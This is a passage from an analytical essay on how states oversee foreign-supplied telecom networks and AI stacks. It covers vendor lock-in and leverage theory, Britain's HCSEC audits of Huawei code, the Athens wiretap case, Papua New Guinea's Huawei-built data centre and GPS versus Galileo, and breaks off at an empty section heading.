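# Infrastructure dependence and the oversight of foreign AI systems: what telecom networks show

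## Telecom networks, AI stacks and the states that buy them from abroad

Most countries run their mobile networks on equipment that a few foreign manufacturers designed and built. Governments and companies have begun to buy artificial intelligence in a similar way, getting chips from one foreign company, cloud services from another and access to a model from a third. In both cases, people abroad understand the working system better than anyone in the buyer's country does, and often continue to maintain it. The supplier state is the state whose law governs the supplying company, and the recipient state is the state where the technology is used. What either state can find out about the system after the sale, and what it can do when something goes wrong, depends a good deal on who holds which parts of the system.

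### The parts of a mobile network

Ericsson's *5 key facts about 5g radio access networks*, an introduction from the Swedish company that makes much of this equipment, divides a mobile network into five domains, starting with the handset. The radio access network consists of the masts and rooftop sites that connect handsets by radio. Each site, or base station, has an antenna and processors, which *Basic Architecture*, a chapter of an open textbook on 5G, treats as the analogue and digital components of one machine. The core is a far smaller set of computers at the centre of the network. It checks that a handset belongs to a real subscriber, tracks the subscriber's movements and routes data to its destination, according to *Mobile Network*, a reference page from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Transport links, such as fibre and microwave, join the radio sites to the core.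 The fifth domain is the management software, which engineers use to configure the other equipment and watch for faults.

An intruder could do much more damage from some of these parts than from others. The EU (2019) pooled its member states' national risk assessments of 5G and rated the core as critical, along with the software that coordinates the network's functions. It rated the radio network high and the transport links moderate to high. The most sensitive data passes through the core, and a compromise there can spread to the whole service, whereas trouble elsewhere may stay in one area or one function. Management software matters because whoever controls it controls the equipment that carries calls. The British government's guidance to phone companies, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), takes the same view.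 It describes the management plane, meaning the systems that configure and monitor everything else, as the most powerful part of a network, and warns that attacks on it tend to be quiet and can last for years.

Radio equipment is the hardest part of a network to replace. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says changing it is slow and costly because there is so much of it, spread all over the country. A government can therefore keep a distrusted supplier out of the core while that supplier's equipment remains on thousands of masts. 5G also makes the line between the core and the radio network less clear, since operators are likely to move some sensitive core functions closer to the user.

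### Vendor, operator and regulator

The vendor designs and sells the equipment. The operator is the phone company that buys it, runs the network and sells the service to the public. The regulator is the public body that holds the operator to the rules.

Most of the law applies to operators rather than their equipment suppliers. A phone company in the EU needs a legal authorisation, and national authorities can enforce its conditions, but the company that made the equipment may have its headquarters, factories and senior engineers on another continent. In the UK, ministers set telecom security policy, and the regulator Ofcom monitors operators and can fine them. The National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice to both Ofcom and the operators but does not report operators to Ofcom. Operators cannot transfer their legal responsibility to suppliers, and the government expects them to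 include security requirements in supplier contracts. A British official who wants a foreign vendor to change its practices will therefore normally press the operator, which will then press the vendor.

### Why the vendor stays after the sale

Buying network equipment starts a relationship with the vendor that may last as long as the equipment does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology divides the purchase into the equipment, a support contract, the later upgrade or replacement, and the final decommissioning. The support contract covers training, software fixes, new features, advice, replacements for failed units and direct help when the network has problems. If the equipment would take years or a great deal of money to replace, the operator comes to rely on the vendor to keep the network secure as well as working.

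Some of this help requires the vendor's staff to log in to the operator's network. An operator may give an outside company administrator access because it has hired that company to run part of the network, or because only the manufacturer's engineers can fix the most difficult faults. One such company often serves several operators, so an attacker who breaks into it, or a malicious employee, could reach several national networks. Industrial Cyber's *EU releases comprehensive risk assessment report on cybersecurity, resilience of communication networks* describes European officials' concern that suppliers often have regular access for support, maintenance and updates.

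5G has deepened suppliers' involvement in the networks. Software running on more general-purpose computers now does much of the work that specialised hardware did in older networks. This makes flaws easier to patch, but it also means more frequent updates, in which operators install code they did not write. The EU expected this to raise operators' exposure to their suppliers considerably, and noted that much of the specialist support already came from outside the Union. British regulations require operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure that they could, if necessary, run their networks without any people, equipment or stored data outside the United Kingdom.

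### Who sells the equipment

Five companies sell nearly all the world's radio network equipment. Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea took 96 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro Group (2026). Huawei and Ericsson alone held nearly two-thirds of the market in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share*. In 2025 rankings from the research firm Omdia, reported in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*, Huawei led in Asia and Oceania, in the Middle East and Africa, and in Latin America, while Ericsson led in Europe and North America. No American company is among the five, so even the United States buys its radio networks mainly from abroad.

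Price is only part of the reason a state ends up with a particular vendor. A researcher writing in The Conversation found that at least 38 African countries had worked closely with Chinese companies on fibre networks, data centres or technical training. On this account, the attraction was a package in which Huawei or ZTE handled the engineering, procurement and construction, and Chinese banks supplied state-backed finance. A government with little revenue and a large territory to cover could not easily choose a better radio from a company that offered no loan.

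### The layers of an AI stack

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to run an AI service, and it is convenient to count five:

- **Chips** are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic.
- **The data centre** is the building that houses the chips, with its power, cooling and network connections.
- **Cloud software** divides the computing power among customers, checks who they are and starts and stops their programs.
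- **The model** is the trained system itself. In practice it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer's training process has set.
- **The application** is what a person actually uses, such as a chatbot or a program that helps a tax office answer letters.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Some models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and users can reach the model only through the developer's servers or those of a licensed cloud company. Others are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

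Officials and researchers divide the AI stack into layers differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, named chips, clouds, models and applications in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a talk published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the opening notice of the American AI Exports Program, has no separate cloud layer but adds data pipelines and security measures. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) lists 14 layers and 137 elements, including materials such as helium.

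Liu and Turobov distinguish between countries whose companies supply part of the supply chain and countries where the activity takes place, and the two often differ. Swiss companies account for nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone gives the government control. A foreign-owned data centre is a building under local law, which has some value, but its location does not ensure that the government can learn anything about the models inside.

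The layers can also come from different countries. Data centres full of American chips now serve Chinese models (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*), so a recipient state may be dealing with two supplier states for one chatbot.

### Three ways a foreign model reaches a country

When a model is *served from abroad*, the user's question travels over the internet to a data centre in another country, where the model computes an answer and returns it. Little besides the user's device is in the recipient state. The company that runs the servers can replace the model with a new version overnight, adjust its filters or close an account without anyone in the recipient state having to do anything.

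A model can also be *hosted in the country* by a foreign company. Local courts and inspectors can then reach the servers and the weights on their disks, but the foreign company's staff still administer them. The closest telecom precedent is the phone company that moves part of its network onto a commercial cloud. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tells British operators that do this to treat the cloud provider as an outside administrator, and to work out what would happen if their servers lost contact with the control plane, the software the provider uses to manage the service. That instruction carries over directly to AI. If the control plane is abroad, an event in another jurisdiction can make a data centre on a country's own soil fail or change its behaviour.

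The model can also be *run locally from published weights*. A ministry, university or company downloads the file and runs it on computers it controls. It can keep the old version when a new one is released, or retrain its copy for its own purposes. The developer has no technical means of recalling the file and receives no record of how people use it. The operator still needs chips, probably foreign ones, and depends on the developer for new versions.

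These arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who holds the logs (records of each user's queries and the model's responses) and who controls updates.

| How the model arrives | Weights | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served from abroad | The developer or its licensed cloud, abroad | The company running the servers, abroad | The company running the servers |
| Hosted in the country by a foreign company | The foreign company, on machines inside the recipient state | The foreign company, on local machines or abroad, depending on contract and law | The foreign company, often from abroad |
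| Run locally from published weights | Anyone who has downloaded a copy | The local operator | The local operator, who can install or refuse each new version |

A country's row in the table depends mostly on who runs the servers, so open weights alone do not put it in the bottom row. If citizens use an open-weight model through its developer's own website, the developer abroad holds the logs and controls the updates, just as it would for a closed model. If a foreign cloud company hosts the same model inside the country, the cloud company holds the logs and picks the version, and the developer may see nothing.

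### The comparison with 5G

American officials have openly linked phone networks to AI. Kratsios told the CSIS audience that the idea of an AI export programme went back to the first Trump administration, when he travelled the world asking fellow ministers to "rip and replace Huawei". The ministers declined, even though they could buy what he regarded as better Western equipment, because the United States had no package to offer them. He thinks the stakes are higher with AI, since governments will feed tax, health and other records into whichever models they adopt. Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, an account of another talk that month, reports that 5G taught him the importance of being the "default" technology.

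Analysts outside government make similar comparisons. Stephen Lang, a retired US ambassador, argues in CSIS's *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* that Beijing's support for Huawei and ZTE gave them a protected home market from which to expand, and that Chinese cloud companies are now following the same course. Botting (2025), in *America's AI Export Strategy*, compares the AI race to Huawei's growth across Africa, Europe and Asia, citing that growth as an example of subsidies entrenching a supplier.

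These arguments are mostly about market share rather than knowing what a system does. The Washington Examiner opinion column *America has a plan to win the AI export race* comes closer to the second subject. It claims that choosing an AI vendor is also a choice about governance, and that this choice is nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place.

How well the telecom comparison fits depends on how a country gets access to the model. A foreign company that hosts a model inside the country is much like a telecom vendor with administrator access, but it also does the operator's job, so there may be no local licensed company for a regulator to press. Published weights are like equipment that a buyer owns and runs without a support contract. A model served from abroad has no good telecom counterpart. The nearest would be a country with no phone company of its own that sent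 every call through exchanges in another country.

### What oversight means

Oversight of a deployed system is the ability to see what it does, test it, set conditions on it, and stop or change it. An overseer can have some of these abilities without the others, and each has its own requirements.

To see how a system is being used, a state needs records. British phone companies must monitor access to the critical parts of their networks, and the equivalent for an AI service is the log of prompts and answers. To test a system, a state needs access to the system itself and the freedom to try things the supplier has not prepared for. Anyone with an account can put questions to a closed model, but a tester who has the weights can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same system. To set conditions, a state needs a company or person who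 has something to lose by ignoring them, which is why telecom law relies so heavily on the domestic operator.

Stopping or changing an AI system requires control over the machines or the connection, but the two are not equally easy. A recipient state can block a foreign chatbot at its border even if it cannot change the chatbot's responses. A ministry that runs a model from published weights can stop or change its own copy, but not one that a criminal has downloaded.

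Supplier states need the same four abilities to oversee what their companies have sold. While a model stays on a domestic developer's servers, the supplier state can seek all four through that developer. Once the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw the model does not remove the copies that people abroad have already made.

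## What dependence, lock-in and leverage mean

A government may have full legal power to switch off a foreign system but be unable to bear the consequences. If the phone network would fail within months of the vendor's departure, officials will hesitate to order the vendor out, and the vendor's home government may exploit that hesitation. A state is *dependent* on a supplier when losing that supplier would do it serious harm and finding a replacement would be slow or expensive. *Lock-in* is the part of dependence that comes from the cost of switching. *Leverage* is the ability to change someone's decisions by threatening a loss they can avoid by complying. A country can depend heavily on a supplier that never threatens it, and a company can dominate a market without having leverage over anyone in it.

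### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that what a country gains from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped. A state that could interrupt the trade therefore had power over its partner, which he called the influence effect. He distinguished it from the supply effect, by which imports make a state richer and better armed. The influence grows with how long and painful it would be for the partner to adjust.

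His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought much of what Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia exported, while their goods made up only a small part of German trade. Ending trade between Germany and Bulgaria would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but only an inconvenience for Germany. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing about the book's recent revival, stresses that a dominant state could deliberately shape its trade this way.

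On this account, an economy's size is a poor guide to its power. David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than its economic size would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their framework measures how much pressure a country could apply by threatening to disrupt trade, not how often such threats work.

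### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish a country's sensitivity to disruption from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts the country while its government's policies stay the same. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the government has changed its policies to cope.

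They illustrate the difference with two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first. If one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is far more vulnerable. For the same reason, they warn against judging vulnerability by import figures alone. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but judging the exporters' power also requires knowing how much time and money it would take to obtain a substitute.

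Phone networks and AI services can differ sharply in sensitivity and vulnerability. An office whose staff use a foreign chatbot all day will feel an outage within minutes, so it is very sensitive. If it can open an account with another company next week, it is hardly vulnerable. A phone company that loses its equipment vendor may notice little on the first day because its masts keep working, but it will have trouble later, when parts fail and nobody can supply new ones.

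### Lock-in

Switching costs are what a buyer pays only because it is changing supplier. For a phone company, they include new radios, crews to climb the masts, retraining, and temporarily running two systems side by side. To switch, an organisation that has built its software around one AI model has to rewrite its instructions to the model, retest the results and move its records.

Switching costs let the existing supplier charge more than a rival would for the same job. The buyer gains nothing by leaving until the total extra charge exceeds the cost of switching. Suppliers know this, so they compete hard for the first sale, while the buyer is still free to choose. Very low opening offers are therefore normal in markets with high switching costs. Such an offer may reflect a state subsidy or a strategic plan, but it does not prove either.

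A buyer can also be locked in because others use the same system. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, give the example of Facebook, which has held off competitors with arguably better products because users lose out by switching if their friends stay. Economists such as W. Brian Arthur had already described how a technology that gets ahead early can stay ahead because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Farrell and Newman apply this idea to countries. Once most of the world's banks or businesses use one system, a government that dislikes it must persuade many others to leave at the same time.

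### A worked example

An invented example illustrates these ideas, with all amounts in millions of euros. Suppose the harm from a cut-off equals the monthly loss without the service, times the months needed to replace it, plus the cost of the replacement. In every case, cutting the country off would cost the supplier 30, mostly in lost sales.

If going without a phone network costs 10 a month, and replacing it takes 24 months and costs 60, the total harm from losing it is 10 × 24 + 60 = 300.

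If the same country has a fallback, such as a second network from another vendor, that restores 80 percent of the service after one month, the harm falls to 116. The first month still costs 10, the remaining 23 months cost 2 each, or 46 in total, and the replacement still costs 60.

Finally, if the absence of an AI model also costs 10 a month, but a government department can replace the model in one month at a cost of 5, the harm is 15.

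| Invented case | Loss while service is missing | Cost of replacement | Harm to the recipient | Supplier's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no fallback | 240 | 60 | 300 | 30 |
| Network, 80% fallback after one month | 56 | 60 | 116 | 30 |
| Easily replaced model | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |

In the first case the recipient would lose ten times as much as the supplier, so a threat carries great weight. With the fallback, the recipient would lose just under four times as much, which still leaves the supplier with leverage. In the third case the supplier would lose twice as much as the recipient, and a sensible recipient would refuse any demand that cost it more than 15. This would be true even if the supplier had 90 percent of the world market, provided the remaining 10 percent included an adequate replacement.

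Most of the 300 comes from waiting for the replacement. Halving that time to 12 months would save 120, twice the price of the new network. The example also shows the difference between lock-in and the threat of a cut-off. If the country changes vendors at its own pace while the old network keeps running, it pays only the 60, which limits how much the vendor can overcharge. The other 240 arises only if the service stops before its replacement is ready. A foreign government that can stop the service can therefore threaten a much larger loss than a company that only wants a higher price.

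The formula assumes that service stops on the day of the cut-off. This is more accurate for an AI model served from abroad than for a phone network, whose equipment keeps running for a time without its maker's support. If the network's service declined steadily from full to nothing over the 24 months, the average loss would be 5 a month and the total harm 180. The AI model's figure of 15 also assumes that the same government cannot also cut off the replacement. If one supplier state cut off every comparable model at once, and the next-best option took a year to set up, the harm would be 125.

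### Leverage held and leverage used

These sums measure what a supplier could threaten, but a threat can still fail. Keohane and Nye distinguish power as resources from power as control over outcomes, and they attribute much of the gap to bargaining. The weaker side may care more about the issue and be willing to suffer more, as North Vietnam was against the United States. A small government may also be more united than a large one.

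A supplier state may have trouble controlling its own exporters too. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union needed American grain more than American farmers needed Soviet buyers. Without the grain, the Soviets would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat, while the United States could store it or give it away as food aid. Keohane and Nye thought this gave Washington a bargaining tool only as long as the interest groups that profited from the trade did not control the policy. Conversely, a government may order a cut-off that its exporters would never have chosen. In the invented example, the loss of 30 falls mainly on a company, and the government may bear little of it.

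*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, a 1988 article in *International Organization*, raises a more basic objection. It uses bargaining theory to argue that being the less dependent side does not by itself bring political influence. The less dependent state can use its position to get better commercial terms. To get a political concession as well, it has to offer something in exchange, and both sides must prefer that deal to bargaining over commercial terms alone. By this reasoning, a state that supplies AI and wants a recipient to drop an audit requirement may have to offer something in return, perhaps cheaper chips.

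The argument fits negotiations better than sudden decisions about security. When the US Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days and without regard to alliances. Users abroad lost access and could not have prevented this by complying with any demand. Strictly, this was dependence without leverage, although a government that has seen it happen may give more weight to the next American request.

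Leverage can also work without an explicit threat. A recipient that expects retaliation may drop a rule before proposing it, so counting public threats, such as Chinese officials' warnings about trade if countries excluded Huawei, will miss some of the effect. Using leverage is also risky, because the target looks for ways to escape or strike back. Keohane and Nye give the extreme case of Japan, which responded to the American embargo of 1940–41 by attacking Pearl Harbor and the Philippines.

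### Chokepoints and panopticons

Hirschman, and later Keohane and Nye, thought mainly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman start from networks in which most traffic passes through a few central points, or hubs. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover two ways to use them. The *chokepoint effect* is a state's ability to limit or punish others' use of a hub, including by cutting them off. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else, is a state's ability to collect information that passes through a hub.

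A state can use a nearby hub for leverage only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments, with the internet. SWIFT connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needed its allies' agreement to watch the traffic or exclude a country. American companies ran so many of the internet's hubs that Washington could gather information alone, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's removal from the network.

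That was the position in 2019. For frontier models, the June 2026 order showed that export control law gives Washington the missing instrument.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the phenomenon as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network. That definition suits chokepoints, but a state can also benefit from watching people it never bargains with. The easily replaced model in the invented example would make a poor chokepoint, since losing it costs the department only 15. But as long as the model is hosted abroad, every question the department's staff type reaches foreign servers. A ministry that runs published weights on its own machines avoids being cut off from the model or watched through it, though its chips may still come through a chokepoint.

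### When bargaining power moves to the host

Leverage can also shift towards the recipient state. Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, described this shift, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before it invests, a foreign company can go elsewhere, so the host government has to offer it good terms. Once the company has sunk money into a mine or an oil field, it cannot move the asset. Local people learn the business, and the government comes to see the original terms as too generous. It raises taxes or adds conditions, and in some cases takes the asset over.

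The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s fitted the theory, though some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and received nothing.

In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and concluded that bargains in manufacturing have no built-in tendency to shift towards the host country, unlike those in mining. Eden and colleagues explain that a manufacturer's know-how is harder to copy, and that a company which keeps bringing new technology keeps the host dependent on it. In the Mexican car industry, the government's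 position was strongest when the foreign companies first wanted to enter, and weakened after they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers.

Copper ore doesn't change when the mining company leaves, but a phone network needs spare parts and security fixes, and an AI service needs working chips and eventually a newer model. If the host can keep the asset running safely enough until a replacement is ready, possessing it therefore gives the host more leverage than the supplier gets from controlling updates and spares. In the invented example, the replacement takes 24 months. If the network could run for 30 months without its vendor, the service would never stop, and the cut-off would cost the country only the 60 it pays for the new network. If the network failed after six months, the country would also lose 10 a month for the remaining 18, bringing the total harm to 240.

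When a supplier puts a data centre in another country, both sides face the same problem. The host can stop the supplier from removing the machines, but how long they stay useful depends on who can repair them and who holds the control plane.

### GPS and Galileo

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a good test of these ideas because the United States had great power over it but rarely used that power to threaten anyone. The American military built the satellites and let anyone with a receiver use the civilian signal for free. Until May 2000, it deliberately made that signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, under a policy called Selective Availability. President Clinton ended the policy, and his administration said the military could now deny the signal in a particular region if national security required it.

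European governments were American allies and had little reason to expect such treatment, but in 2002 they still decided to develop their own system, Galileo. One of their main arguments was that transport and other essential services should not rely on a signal that a foreign military controlled. Europe also wanted contracts for its space industry and a share of the market for navigation equipment. American defence officials objected, in part because the planned Galileo signals would have overlapped with a new military GPS signal, making it hard to jam one without jamming the other. The two sides settled this in a 2004 agreement.

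GPS gave the United States an unusual mix of powers over Europe. European users paid nothing for the signal, so Washington could not exploit lock-in by raising the price. There was no panopticon effect, because receivers only listen and the satellites gave no information about who was using them. The United States did control a chokepoint, but degrading the signal worldwide also hurt American pilots and shipping. Regional denial was a more credible threat because it spared most American users. Europe was highly vulnerable by Keohane and Nye's definition, because a replacement would take so long. Galileo, Europe's own system, began its first services in December 2016, about fourteen years after the decision to develop it.

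Most European users kept using GPS after Galileo arrived. Modern receivers combine signals from several systems, so each system can back up the others. When a fault took Galileo's signals out of service for about a week in July 2019, ordinary phones kept finding their position with GPS.

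## Auditing foreign telecom equipment

To judge the risk of using a foreign supplier, a government needs to know what the supplier's equipment does. An audit, in which someone other than the supplier examines a system, can establish what the system contains or how it behaves. Telecom equipment is hard to audit because most of its behaviour depends on software that the supplier wrote and keeps changing. Britain's attempt to audit Huawei is unusually well documented because the board that supervised the work published a report every year from 2015 to 2021.

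### Britain's evaluation centre

Huawei became a large supplier in Britain after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. Vodafone, EE, O2 and others later became customers. In 2010 Huawei and the government agreed on a way to manage the risks, and that November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its engineers looked for weaknesses in the Huawei products that British operators used and reported them to the operators, the government and Huawei.

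The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* describes a centre that Huawei owned and paid for in full. Huawei employed the staff, but their first duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They needed Developed Vetting, the British government clearance that intelligence officers hold, and GCHQ sponsored their applications. The independence of the centre's examinations therefore depended on how well this arrangement protected the staff from their employer.

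After a parliamentary committee asked for more scrutiny in 2013, the government set up the HCSEC Oversight Board. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats alongside government departments. If the members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with HCSEC. They reported only minor problems. According to the board's second annual report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*, one was that the chief executive of Huawei UK set the HCSEC director's bonus and could have used it to influence him. The board already knew about this risk and accepted it.

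HCSEC tested some products individually, partly with automated tools. It also rebuilt parts of operators' networks, using the operators' real settings where possible, and looked for ways to break in. It completed five tests of individual products in 2014 and 42 in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in each of its first three annual reports, including *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei were sufficiently mitigated.

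### Matching the code to the network

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Reading the source code helps an auditor only if the binary in the network came from that code. To check this, auditors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the vendor's binary. The board called a match *binary equivalence*, which allows differences between the two files if the auditors can explain them.

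HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to hand over all the code, and sent new packages during 2017. All of them contained more code than the old ones, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). HCSEC had therefore been reviewing incomplete code for about six years. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, but auditors cannot check code for flaws if they never receive it.

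Having all the code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably get the same result when it compiled the same code twice. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why. The virtual machines on which Huawei compiled its software often contained files left over from earlier jobs. Some of the compiling tools were long out of date, and some produced different output depending on how the computer was set up. Components with the same version number could have quite different contents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had taken over GCHQ's role in the scheme, concluded that Huawei itself might not know exactly what was in a given release.

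By 2018 the engineers had achieved a match for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it required other software they did not have. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified matches for eight releases. The HCSEC Oversight Board still called this a "bespoke project" because Huawei had made a special effort for Britain without changing how it normally produced software. Eight releases also met the standard in 2020, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), and Huawei promised matches for every official release of network equipment sold in Britain from December 2020.

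Even a perfect match establishes only that the auditors have read the right code. The code may still be badly written.

### What the auditors found in the code

In 2018 the board lowered its verdict to "limited assurance". Besides the missing link between source code and binary, it was worried about old third-party software in Huawei's products. The most serious case was an operating system whose normal support would end in 2020, although Huawei planned to support products containing it for longer. All programs on this system shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into one could take over the rest.

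The 2019 report contains the most detailed evidence. HCSEC compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the second of which was supposed to include the company's improvements. It checked how each version used OpenSSL, a free component that many products use to encrypt connections. A well-run project keeps one up-to-date copy, so that programmers have to fix each flaw only once. The first version contained 70 full copies of four different releases of OpenSSL, and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The second had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

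HCSEC also counted the commands that copy data from one part of memory to another. The unsafe versions do not check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much may be able to overwrite other parts of memory and take control. Under Huawei's own rules, programmers were supposed to use the safe versions. HCSEC examined a circuit board that handled data from untrusted sources, where the rules mattered most.

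| Type of command | Safe uses | Unsafe uses | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a block of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Assembling formatted text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

Overall, about one use in eight was unsafe. In some places the source code contained a command with "safe" in its name that a hidden definition turned back into the unsafe one, so someone reading the main code would have thought the programmer had fixed the problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

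These flaws could have let an attacker read users' traffic or shut down parts of a network, though the design of British operators' networks made this harder. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. It pointed out that many kinds of attacker could exploit the flaws.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei 2019). The evidence did not establish this. The NCSC had given its opinion about the cause of the defects HCSEC had found, but HCSEC could not yet confirm that the code it had read was the code in the network. The absence of backdoors would also have given little reassurance to an operator whose equipment contained ten published flaws, because a foreign intelligence service can use an accidental flaw it knows about just as well as one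 it planted.

### The Athens wiretaps

Greece's largest mobile operator, Vodafone Greece, used exchanges made by Sweden's Ericsson, a company Greek officials had no particular reason to distrust. From about August 2004 until March 2005, intruders listened to the Greek prime minister's calls through those exchanges. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, activists and journalists among the other targets. The abstract of *The Athens affair* (2007) adds the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy, and puts the number of prominent people affected at more than 100.

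Phone exchanges have a wiretapping function that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls with legal permission. The intruders added 6,500 lines of code to four exchanges and used this function to tap the numbers they chose. According to The Register (2007), they probably had physical access to the control terminals at several exchanges. They hid their changes from Vodafone's technicians and probably tampered with the checksums used during maintenance. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it should change if anyone alters the file. But an intruder who controls the system that reports the checksum can make it keep reporting the old number.

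The operator discovered the taps by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their code, and a mistake in the update stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson for help, and Ericsson's engineers found the extra code in early March. Vodafone Greece's chief executive ordered its removal and later explained that the company had to react immediately. That ended the wiretapping, but probably also warned the intruders before investigators could trace them. The investigators had few records to work with. In his post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, describes the logging and procedures as severely lacking.

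Auditors could have found the intruders' code by copying the software out of the working exchanges, using tools the intruders could not have altered, and comparing it with a clean release. Reading Ericsson's source code in Sweden would not have helped, because the intruders' code was never part of it. Nothing public suggests that Ericsson as a company took part. But a Greek contractor had done much of the exchange software's development, so people in Athens as well as Sweden knew its unusual programming language. Choosing a vendor from a friendly country lowers the risk that the vendor will attack its customers, but does little about people who get into the equipment after delivery.

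### Papua New Guinea's data centre

Huawei built a national data centre in Port Moresby, the capital of Papua New Guinea, to store the government's entire archive. A US$53 million loan from China's state-owned Exim Bank paid for the centre, which opened in 2018 (Capacity 2020). *From Huawei to Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on The Yegiora Files, a blog about the country's foreign relations, argues that the government put immediate development needs first when it chose Huawei, and that Australia was slow to offer an alternative.

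In August 2020 the *Australian Financial Review* described a 65-page security review of the centre. The review found outdated encryption software and weak firewall settings. According to the NZ Herald's summary, it stated with "high confidence" that outsiders could easily intercept data, and said the security settings would not detect someone connecting remotely. These findings concern how one site was set up, not how Huawei wrote its software, which dozens of specialists in Banbury took years to examine.

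Papua New Guinea's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the review and Australia funded it, according to RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020). A contractor hired by Australia's foreign ministry wrote the review. Capacity attributes it to an Australian think tank, which conflicts with both other accounts. Australia had also helped pay for the cyber security centre, according to *Launch of the National Cyber Security Centre* by the Australian High Commission in Papua New Guinea.

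Australia was hardly neutral, since it had asked Papua New Guinea in 2018 to drop Huawei from a 5,457-kilometre cable project and the government had refused. The findings may still be right, and a second team could easily have checked the age of the encryption software. But the review is unpublished, according to CIPS, an Indonesian policy institute, so outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei chose the weak settings, the contract allowed them or someone neglected the system after handover.

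A government that borrows auditing expertise from abroad comes to rely on one foreign state for information about another. Papua New Guinea's Department of ICT has since reported that its minister wants a full review of cyber cooperation with Australia, so that the cooperation fits Papua New Guinea's own digital priorities.

### Four conditions for a useful audit

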